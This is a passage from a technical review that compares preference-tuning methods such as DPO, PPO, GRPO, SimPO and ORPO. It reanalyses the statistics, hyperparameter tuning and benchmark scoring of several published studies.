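They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. Scores ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Dataset size mattered little, as HelpSteer scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs and HH-RLHF scored 58.1 with 158,530. The best datasets had AI-written responses and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. No dataset changed the factuality score by as much as one point.

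They then ran PPO and DPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For each PPO run, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and reused the prompts from those pairs. Each of the last three columns gives PPO's lead over DPO in one category.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
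| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | 6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 | −2.5 | 2.3 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues list safety among the capabilities that PPO improves most relative to DPO, but the average safety gain of 2.3 points comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO scored higher on safety by an average of 0.2 points. Excluding safety from the overall score halves PPO's average lead to about 0.35 points.

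PPO's lead in coding is more consistent, but much of it comes from DPO making the starting model worse. PPO's coding scores stayed between 45.6 and 47.7, close to the starting model's 45.1, while DPO's fell as low as 39.0. With Nectar, DPO lost 6 points in coding and gained 11.5 in truthfulness, while PPO gained 0.5 in coding and 3.5 in truthfulness. One explanation is that PPO changed the model less. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence from the starting model would test this.

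Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's overall lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. A paired t-test on the five printed averages gives a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from just above zero to 1.3 points. The test cannot account for everything the runs share, including the starting checkpoint and the benchmarks. In an appendix, the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scores 61.7, half a point below its score in the main comparison. That difference is not much smaller than PPO's mean lead.

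PPO also led on another base model, Llama 3 8B, where it averaged 64.9 to DPO's 64.1 with UltraFeedback data. (The paper's text states the opposite, evidently by mistake.) But this time nearly all of the lead came from instruction following, where PPO was 5.6 points ahead, and PPO trailed DPO in truthfulness and safety.

### Is the data more important than the algorithm?

Ivison and colleagues rank the quality of preference data above the choice of algorithm. The obvious evidence compares the gap between DPO's best and worst scores across 14 datasets (9.5 points) with PPO's average lead over DPO (0.7 points). These gaps are not comparable, because a range tends to grow with the number of options. If scores varied at random around a common mean, the range over 14 of them would be about three times the typical gap between two.

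A fairer measure is the average gap between two datasets chosen at random from the 14, which is 2.5 points. On the five matched datasets, the average gap is 2.9 points under DPO and 2.8 under PPO. The gap between datasets is still larger than the gap between algorithms, but the ratio drops from about 14 to about 4. The five datasets also rank in the same order under both algorithms, so there is little sign that the best data depends on the algorithm.

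The ratio also depends on which datasets a researcher includes. Much of the 9.5-point span comes from Chatbot Arena's effect on safety, and without the safety category the span is 5.5 points. For a developer who has already chosen UltraFeedback, the remaining choice of how to rank its responses has a smaller effect. Ranking them by the average of the separate ratings instead of the single overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, and this 0.7-point gain equals PPO's mean lead over DPO.

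### What counts as the same data

Ivison and colleagues use "the same data" to mean the same labelled pairs. PPO also used a reward model and about 61,000 responses that the policy generated during training. It took much more computing time as well. On UltraFeedback, training the reward model took ten hours and PPO then ran for three days, while DPO took nine hours.

This design fairly tests which pipeline gets more out of a fixed set of labels, because the reward model learned only from those labels. It cannot show that PPO's update rule is better than DPO's. *DDO-RM* (2026), which introduces another method that depends on a reward model, makes this point about its own experiment. It argues that comparing its method with DPO does not hold information equal, and that the clean comparison is with PPO, using the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal number of generated responses.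 Applying that standard to PPO and DPO would mean letting DPO train on new responses that the reward model has ranked.

The reward model also affects PPO's results. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs, PPO's overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8 and its GSM8K score from 53 to 58. They also lowered the KL penalty to suit the larger model, but the learning algorithm stayed the same, and the overall gain was almost as large as PPO's mean lead over DPO. Better reward models did not always help. Training the smaller one on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's overall score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

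*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's next project, did not reproduce PPO's lead. A team that overlapped with Ivison's compared the algorithms on an early Tülu 3 checkpoint with UltraFeedback. The SFT model averaged 55.7, DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5 depending on beta. Length-normalized DPO scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on its settings. In a later comparison with a newer preference mix, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more effort might well have raised PPO's score.

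### A benchmark in which PPO trails

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering HH-RLHF prompts. For each algorithm they tried 27 combinations of settings, with three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the method. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, describes the work as extending a 2024 paper that argued against PPO.

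They list IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N as the top performers. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that scales each update by the reward, often after subtracting a baseline. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge.

| Algorithm | Summarization | HH-RLHF |
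|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

IPO and Best-of-N beat PPO only on summarization. On HH-RLHF, IPO is 8 points behind PPO and Best-of-N is about level with it. DPO leads PPO on both tasks, by 11 and 10 points.

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.4 points. The difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 4.8 points if they are independent, so DPO's leads over PPO are 2.3 and 2.1 standard errors. That is moderate evidence if this was the one planned comparison, and weaker evidence if the pair was picked from 17 algorithms. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summarization could easily be noise.

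Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes are random and a model is truly better on a share $p$ of prompts, the expected win rate is

$$w = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p.$$

PPO's 58% on summarization then corresponds to a true win rate of 70%, and DPO's 69% to 97.5%. The gap grows from 11 points to 27.5, but its standard error grows in the same proportion, from 4.8 to 12, so the evidence is no stronger. The formula caps the expected measured win rate at 70%, yet GRPO won 75%. That may be luck, or the judge's mistakes may favour certain models. Systematic mistakes are the greater worry because the judge and the reward model used in training both come from the Gemma family and may share a bias, which more prompts would not remove.

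Spangher and colleagues write that the DPO in this benchmark is online and collects new preferences during training, whereas Ivison and colleagues tested the offline method. Beta must also have a different role in the online version, because its best value for summarization was 0. In the standard formula, a beta of 0 makes the loss constant, so the model would learn nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

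The most important difference between the two studies is probably the source of DPO's training responses. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on a fixed dataset and PPO on fresh samples, so their comparison changed both the loss and the data source. Spangher and colleagues gave both methods fresh samples. Theory and the summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggest that online sampling could account for most of PPO's advantage. If it does, PPO should lead in the first study and lose that lead in the second.

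Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two changes. They described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for aligning language models, so they used GRPO where the 2024 studies had used PPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three versions of DPO, which took pairs of responses from the starting model, from a copy refreshed every few steps, or from the current model. In every version, a reward model ranked the chat responses and an answer checker graded the mathematics.

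| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Moving DPO online added 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval. Replacing online DPO with GRPO then lowered the mathematics score by 0.6 points and the AlpacaEval score by 8, though GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. The chat gains may be partly inflated, because the reward model favoured long answers and responses grew longer during online training. The mathematics scores do not have this problem, and they also changed more when DPO moved online than when GRPO replaced it.

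Online sampling can explain why PPO lost its lead in Spangher's benchmark, but not why it fell 10 points behind. A weak reward model can't explain the gap by itself either, since GRPO and REINFORCE did well with the same one. The remaining possible causes are PPO's settings and the parts specific to PPO, such as its value model and its limit on step size. Spangher and colleagues suspect that limiting the step size and penalizing divergence together restrict the model too much. But they searched only one PPO-specific setting, the sampling temperature. Their grid did not include the batch size, advantage normalization or a moving reference, the three settings that had decided whether PPO helped or harmed Xu's programming models.

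There is also no single good PPO setup that everyone could adopt. Ivison and colleagues normalized advantages but used a fixed reference and batches of 64. When they quadrupled the number of responses per update, the overall score went from 61.7 to 61.4, and they did not see the benefit that Xu and colleagues had found on code.

Iterative DPO did poorly on programming in Xu's study, which seems to conflict with Lanchantin's results, since both versions of DPO learned from newly generated answers. The studies handled hard problems differently, which may explain the conflict. When the model had found no correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so DPO was again learning from text the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

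The tests also measure different things. Spangher's judge scored responses on the tasks the models had trained for, which favours an algorithm that changes the model a lot to increase reward. Most of Ivison's benchmarks cover other skills, which large changes can harm. An algorithm that changes the model cautiously could therefore rank last on tests like Spangher's and first on tests like Ivison's.

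No experiment can compare PPO and DPO under both online and offline sampling, because PPO needs responses from a recent version of the policy and so has no fully offline form. A fair online comparison would give both algorithms the same reward model, number of samples and tuning budget. It would also help to run them in shared code, which *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) provides for 51 algorithms, including online methods.

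## DPO against its variants in a single training setup

DPO and its offline variants can all learn from the same fixed pairs, so comparing them avoids the main difficulty in comparing DPO with PPO. Two large studies have made this comparison without promoting a method of their own. Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) tuned eight losses separately. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li ran about 240 trainings at mostly shared settings in the OXRL software framework. In both studies, most variants did no better than DPO, but the results for particular losses differed. SimPO was among the best in the tuned study but more than 11 points behind DPO in Li's comparison of 20 losses. ORPO in its original form did badly in the tuned study but came first among Li's 20.

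### Giving every loss an SFT stage and a beta

Unlike the other losses, ORPO and ASFT combine SFT with preference training, and neither has a beta of the kind that DPO has. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed both differences. They moved imitation into a separate SFT stage and multiplied the remaining scores by a beta. Write $s(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$ for the log-odds of a response, with $p(y)$ as in the ORPO formula. The two losses become

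$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)-\beta s(y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta s(y_l)\big).$$

The separate SFT stage was tested on Llama 3.1 8B before beta was added. Both the SFT examples and the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Terms in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
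|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Imitation and preference | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT | Imitation and preference | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT | Preference only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO, trained from the same SFT model, scored 23.4%. Changing the pipeline therefore moved ORPO from almost nine points behind DPO to 0.7 points ahead, a lead smaller than the standard error of either score. DPO still led by 2.2 points on both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard.

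In the middle row, adding an SFT stage did not help while the imitation term stayed in the loss. ORPO improved only when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term from the second stage, which has much the same effect as giving the preference term a very large weight $\lambda$. In the one-stage runs, the best $\lambda$ was 1, the largest of the four values they tried, and ORPO's best learning rate was also the largest in its range. One-stage ORPO might have scored higher than 14.8% with a wider search, so some of the nine-point gain may come from tuning.

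In the main experiments, tuning beta raised ORPO's score on Llama 3.1 8B by a further 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. The effect was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B trained to summarize Reddit posts, where ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points to 87.2%. With beta left at 1, the win rate would have been about 44%, and ASFT would have seemed to improve little on the SFT model's 35.6%.

### Results by model

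For the main chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of beta for each loss and usually three or four learning rates. They ran the same kind of search for summarization and for mathematics, where they used Qwen2.5 models and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions.

The table gives each loss's score at its best settings. The summarization column shows the win rate against reference summaries, the chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics columns show average accuracy on six benchmarks. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are DPO variants that, like ASFT, have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses.

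| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
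| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The losses differ little on summarization. Seven of the eight score between 90.2% and 92.6%, and with 500 test posts, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A pointwise loss scores highest.

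On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. The pairwise losses average 27.7% on AlpacaEval and 20.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.6% and 15.3% for the pointwise losses. Within the pairwise group, AlpacaEval scores differ by only 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.8, so this experiment gives little reason to choose ORPO over DPO. ORPO's first place also depends on a single run. When each loss's three best settings are averaged, ORPO falls to 25.7%, the lowest of the four pairwise losses, and IPO leads with 27.1%. All four pairwise losses still average higher than the pointwise ones.

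On Mistral 7B, the same two groups separated on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the pairwise losses also differed from one another. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a larger gap than that between the group averages on Llama 8B. On AlpacaEval the order was reversed, with IPO at 24.5% and SimPO at 23.1%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise matters most and that the type of score it uses is secondary. This fits the Llama results, but on Mistral the choice among pairwise losses could matter just as much, depending on the test.

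### How strong is the pairwise advantage?

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group leads by at least as much as the pairwise losses did. If the pairwise losses take the top four places, only the actual division gives a lead that large, and the p-value is $1/70$, or 0.014. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it is the same whether the lead is five points or a tenth of a point.

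On Llama 8B, all four measures reached this minimum: the raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench (a set of conversations that an AI judge grades). All four score the same eight trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. On Llama 3B, the raw AlpacaEval win rate and Arena-Hard also reached 0.014, with leads of about 1.5 points, but the length-controlled rate gave 0.057 and MT-Bench 0.44. There is therefore some sign of the pairwise advantage at 3B, but it is smaller and less consistent than at 8B.

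The test shows that the groups differ, but not that the pairwise form is the reason. Cal-DPO, for example, contains a pairwise term as well as two pointwise ones. ORPO and ASFT make a cleaner comparison because, in the formulas above, they use the same score and differ only in whether the loss takes the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points on Llama 8B chat and by 3 points on summarization, and the two were level on Llama 3B chat. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores and used them to train models on mathematics. Including ORPO and ASFT, the pairwise version scored higher in all three comparisons at both sizes, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. The leads at 7B are small enough to be noise, especially since the published error estimates seem to cover repeated sampling of answers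 but not repeated training.

Differences in the number of settings tried probably don't explain the gap on Llama 8B. If the researchers ran every combination they list, they tried between 24 and 36 settings for each pointwise loss, compared with 18 for DPO and IPO, 24 for ORPO and 7 for SimPO. The range of learning rates is a more plausible concern. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest rate in the range, so they might have improved at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might also have improved with a wider range.

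The proposed mechanism is that pointwise losses use capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt. If so, a gap should appear only when a task is moderately difficult for the model. The results fit this, but Gorbatovski and colleagues have no separate measure of difficulty. They call summarization easy and chat with a 3B model hard partly because the losses performed similarly to each other on each task. A stricter test would be to train much larger models on the same chat data, where the gap should disappear if the mechanism is right.

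The ranking also depended on how much SFT came first. The researchers repeated the chat experiment on Llama 8B, using between 1% and 100% of UltraChat for SFT. With 3%, or about 6,200 examples, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO but worse than DPO and IPO. Above 5%, the pairwise losses were generally ahead. The researchers reused the settings that had worked best for each loss after full SFT, so some of the reordering with little SFT data may be due to settings that no longer suited the model.

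### The OXRL experiments

Li's experiments used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the preference pairs were the model's own answers to them. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for every method, and beta was 0.1 for every loss in the main comparison that uses it. Li trained all the weights of the three smaller models. For the 7B model, Li used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

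The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The scores for trained 1.5B models are averages over three runs, which Li repeated after fixing a bug in how the software handled random seeds.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
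| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO went from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B, a reversal Li attributes to scale. At 1.5B, Li also trained 20 losses (DPO and 19 variants) five times each, and no variant was significantly better than DPO. From these results, Li ranks the effects on accuracy as model scale (about 50 points), training paradigm (10), online versus offline training (9) and loss function (1).

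Li's statement that only the loss varied between runs is true of the preference losses but not of SFT, which trained on GSM8K's reference solutions, or SGRPO, which trained on newly generated answers. At 1.5B, the gaps of 5.3 points between SFT and DPO and 8.9 points between SGRPO and DPO therefore reflect differences in data as well as in algorithm. SGRPO also took about four times as long to train as DPO and used two GPUs instead of one.

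### What five runs can detect

The claim that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point rests mainly on the comparison of 20 losses. DPO averaged 49.76%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. ORPO had the highest average, 53.89%, a lead of 4.12 points with a p-value of 0.013. Li made 19 comparisons with DPO and so applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. ORPO's lead was not statistically significant at that threshold.

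The paper states that five runs per loss give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, for effects of at least 1 point or 0.8 standard deviations. The two figures don't match, since 0.8 of 2.27 is 1.8 points, and the design can reliably detect only much larger effects. Suppose two losses have the same standard deviation and their true averages differ by $d$ standard deviations. With $n$ runs of each, the expected value of the test statistic is roughly

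$$d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With five runs of each loss, the test statistic must exceed about 4.3 to pass the corrected threshold. For that to happen 80% of the time, $d\sqrt{5/2}$ must be about 5.4, so $d\approx3.4$, or 7.7 points at DPO's standard deviation. A true improvement the size of ORPO's 4.12 points would be significant only about one time in five, and an effect of 0.8 standard deviations about one time in fifty. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations reliably would take nearly 50 runs of each loss.

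ORPO's runs varied less than DPO's, which slightly lowers the lead it needed, but with the spreads Li observed, that lead was still more than 6 points. An ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. That interval is too optimistic, because ORPO had the highest average of the 19 variants and was probably lucky. Even so, the results are compatible with differences of several points between losses, and they don't support an estimate of about one point.

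The noise estimate is uncertain. In the three repeated runs behind the main table, DPO's standard deviation at 1.5B was only 0.6 points. If that figure is closer to the true value, five runs could detect much smaller effects, and a 4-point lead for ORPO would easily have passed the corrected threshold.

ORPO's result may also have little to do with its preference term. Li used the original version, which includes an imitation term, and at 1.5B imitation alone (SFT) scored 54.4%, above DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO and close to ORPO's 53.9%. The imitation term lowered ORPO's chat results in Gorbatovski's experiments, but it may have helped on GSM8K, where a small model gains a lot from learning how to lay out a solution. This would reconcile the two studies on ORPO, though Li's SFT runs used reference solutions while ORPO imitated the model's own better answers.

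### SimPO at a beta of 0.1

SimPO was the only one of the 19 variants that differed significantly from DPO. It averaged 38.23%, 11.5 points lower than DPO. Li says that the 20 losses ran at their published default settings. For SimPO, the paper lists a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1. That beta is far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, and they also mention a suggestion from researchers at Meta that 10 could work better. PyTorch's documentation gives a default of 2.0. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which also compares several losses, set beta to 2.0 for SimPO and to 0.1 for ORPO and KTO.

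The difference matters because SimPO's beta, unlike DPO's, multiplies a per-token average. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. SimPO's loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$, and the pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$. The table compares Li's settings with those Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base.

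| | $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at which $\beta\Delta=\gamma$ | 0.5 | 5 |
| Influence of a pair with $\Delta=0$ | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Influence of a pair with $\Delta=1$ | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Influence of a pair with $\Delta=2$ | 0.05 | 0.57 |

A lead of 0.5 means that the tokens of the chosen response are, on average, 1.6 times as probable as those of the rejected one, and a lead of 5 means that they are 148 times as probable. At Li's settings, training therefore continues to push apart pairs that the model already separates well, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves. This could explain why SimPO made the 3B model worse than its starting point, but it would not explain SimPO's high score at 7B with the same settings.

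Gorbatovski and colleagues offer some evidence on how SimPO performs in mathematics when tuned. On Qwen2.5 7B, from the same model family as Li's, the best beta for DPO was 0.1, the value Li used. The best beta for SimPO was 20, 200 times Li's value and the largest they searched. With these settings, SimPO still trailed DPO on GSM8K by 4 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B. SimPO may therefore be somewhat worse than DPO at teaching mathematics, but the 11.5-point deficit probably reflects Li's use of the same beta for both methods more than SimPO's loss.

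### Answer format and the effect of scale

Li's main scores use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Flexible extraction is more lenient about where the final number appears. The 3B starting model scores 10.69% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible extraction, so most of the answers marked wrong under strict matching were correct but in the wrong format. This also explains why the 3B model appears worse at arithmetic than the 1.5B model.

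Li also reports flexible scores for the first set of runs, before the seeding bug was fixed:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.9 | – |
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.3 | – | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | – | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

At 7B, DPO now comes first and SimPO, previously the best method, comes fourth of five. Even under strict matching, SimPO led DPO at 7B by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the choice of test problems alone. The ranking still changes with size, since SFT falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B, but SimPO's rise from worst to best depends on the scoring rule. Li acknowledges that format drives the inversion and suggests that training without a reference policy encourages well-formatted answers.

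Whether training helped the 3B model also depends on the scoring rule. Under strict matching, SFT raised the model's score by almost 8 points and DPO by about 4. Under flexible extraction, the three methods Li scored this way all lowered it by around 20 points.

These format failures undermine the estimated effect of scale. Li attributes a gain of 67.9 points to scale because DPO with LoRA scored 16.0% at 3B and 83.9% at 7B. But the starting model's score rises by 65 points between those sizes, largely because the 7B model follows the format. Under flexible extraction, the 3B starting model scores 62.9%, only 22 points below the 7B model after DPO. Li also tested the 1.5B and 7B models with eight worked examples in the prompt and the 0.5B model with none.

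LoRA could also explain the change in ranking, because only the 7B runs in the main comparison used it. Li therefore trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference. SFT scored 18.4% and 18.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. What Li calls a two-by-two factorial has only three of its four cells filled, because full training at 7B was too expensive. The 3B comparison is also a weak test of LoRA, because the strict scores there mostly measure formatting.

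### Why the spread shrinks on MATH

At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K and 0.54 points on MATH. Li concludes that the algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trained for. More than half of the GSM8K gap comes from SimPO, which scored 10.4 points below the next-worst method. MATH has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the five methods are indistinguishable on it.

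The methods would also be indistinguishable on MATH if training on GSM8K had no effect on MATH scores. Li's results on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning suggest this explanation, since the starting model averaged 59.3% and the trained models scored between 59.0% and 59.5%. The small spread on MATH is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare after training on competition problems. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, online and offline DPO differed on MATH-500.

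### Equal settings and equal tuning

The best values of beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues found show how unequally a shared setting like Li's treats the losses:

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
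| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

No single beta suits every loss in any column. The best beta also changes between columns, by a factor of 33 for DPO and 700 for ORPO, so using each method's published default doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Defaults favour whichever loss was originally tested in the setup closest to the new one.

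Tuning each loss separately takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, while Li's whole project took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700. The GPUs and model sizes differ, but the contrast explains why researchers keep running comparisons at fixed settings. Such a comparison can show how well each method works for someone who has no time to tune it, but it cannot rank the objectives.

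The same caution applies to *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study that compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral 7B, starting from the base model, an SFT model and a released chat model. It tested the trained models on 13 benchmarks and concluded that KTO consistently did best. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the study kept beta fixed. Its results for the chat model are also less clear-cut than its conclusion. KTO led DPO by 4.7 points on GSM8K, but DPO led KTO by 1.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On MT-Bench, IPO scored 7.60 out of 10, while KTO and DPO both scored 7.51.

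Studies that tune each method separately can still disagree. Pan and colleagues also tuned DPO and SimPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. SimPO led by 2.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 13.1% to 10.5%. In Gorbatovski's experiment with the same base model and datasets, DPO led by 0.9 points. The two studies used different SFT recipes and search ranges. Pan and colleagues tried only two values of beta for SimPO, 2.0 and 2.5, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO result at 1.0. A reversal of this size suggests that a lead of two or three points in one tuned comparison may not hold when details of the setup change.

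Methods can also differ in how easy they are to tune. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) reports a grid search in which the best runs of DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored within 0.05 points of one another on average, but SimPO and length-normalized DPO did better than DPO when averaged over all the settings in the grid. Someone who can try only a few settings might therefore prefer one of those two.

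## Experiments on tuning effort

Tuning could explain many of the disagreements between these studies. To measure how much tuning can change a score, researchers can vary only an algorithm's settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did this for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*.

### One algorithm at many settings

The experiments used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci, a dataset the Allen Institute built for Olmo 3. Every model was trained with the same nine combinations of learning rate and beta. The Qwen3 models also had one to nine extra combinations each and repeated the original nine on UltraFeedback pairs, bringing the total to 142 DPO runs. The results were scored on four chat tests, each with two AI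 judges, and on seven static benchmarks, which need no judge. Training and testing took 11,849 GPU-hours.

One of the chat tests gives each model an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. A model rated $D$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The 4B models were trained at 16 settings, with the learning rate and beta each varied by a factor of eight. The best model scored about 295 points above the worst and would beat it 84.5% of the time. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. If that is the gain at the best setting, the model from the worst setting is 119 points below the SFT model and would win only a third of comparisons with it.

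Differences between algorithms can be much smaller. PPO's 42-to-30 lead over DPO in Xu's GPT-4 comparison corresponds to about 40 Elo points if the other 28 prompts count as ties. The models and prompts were different, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

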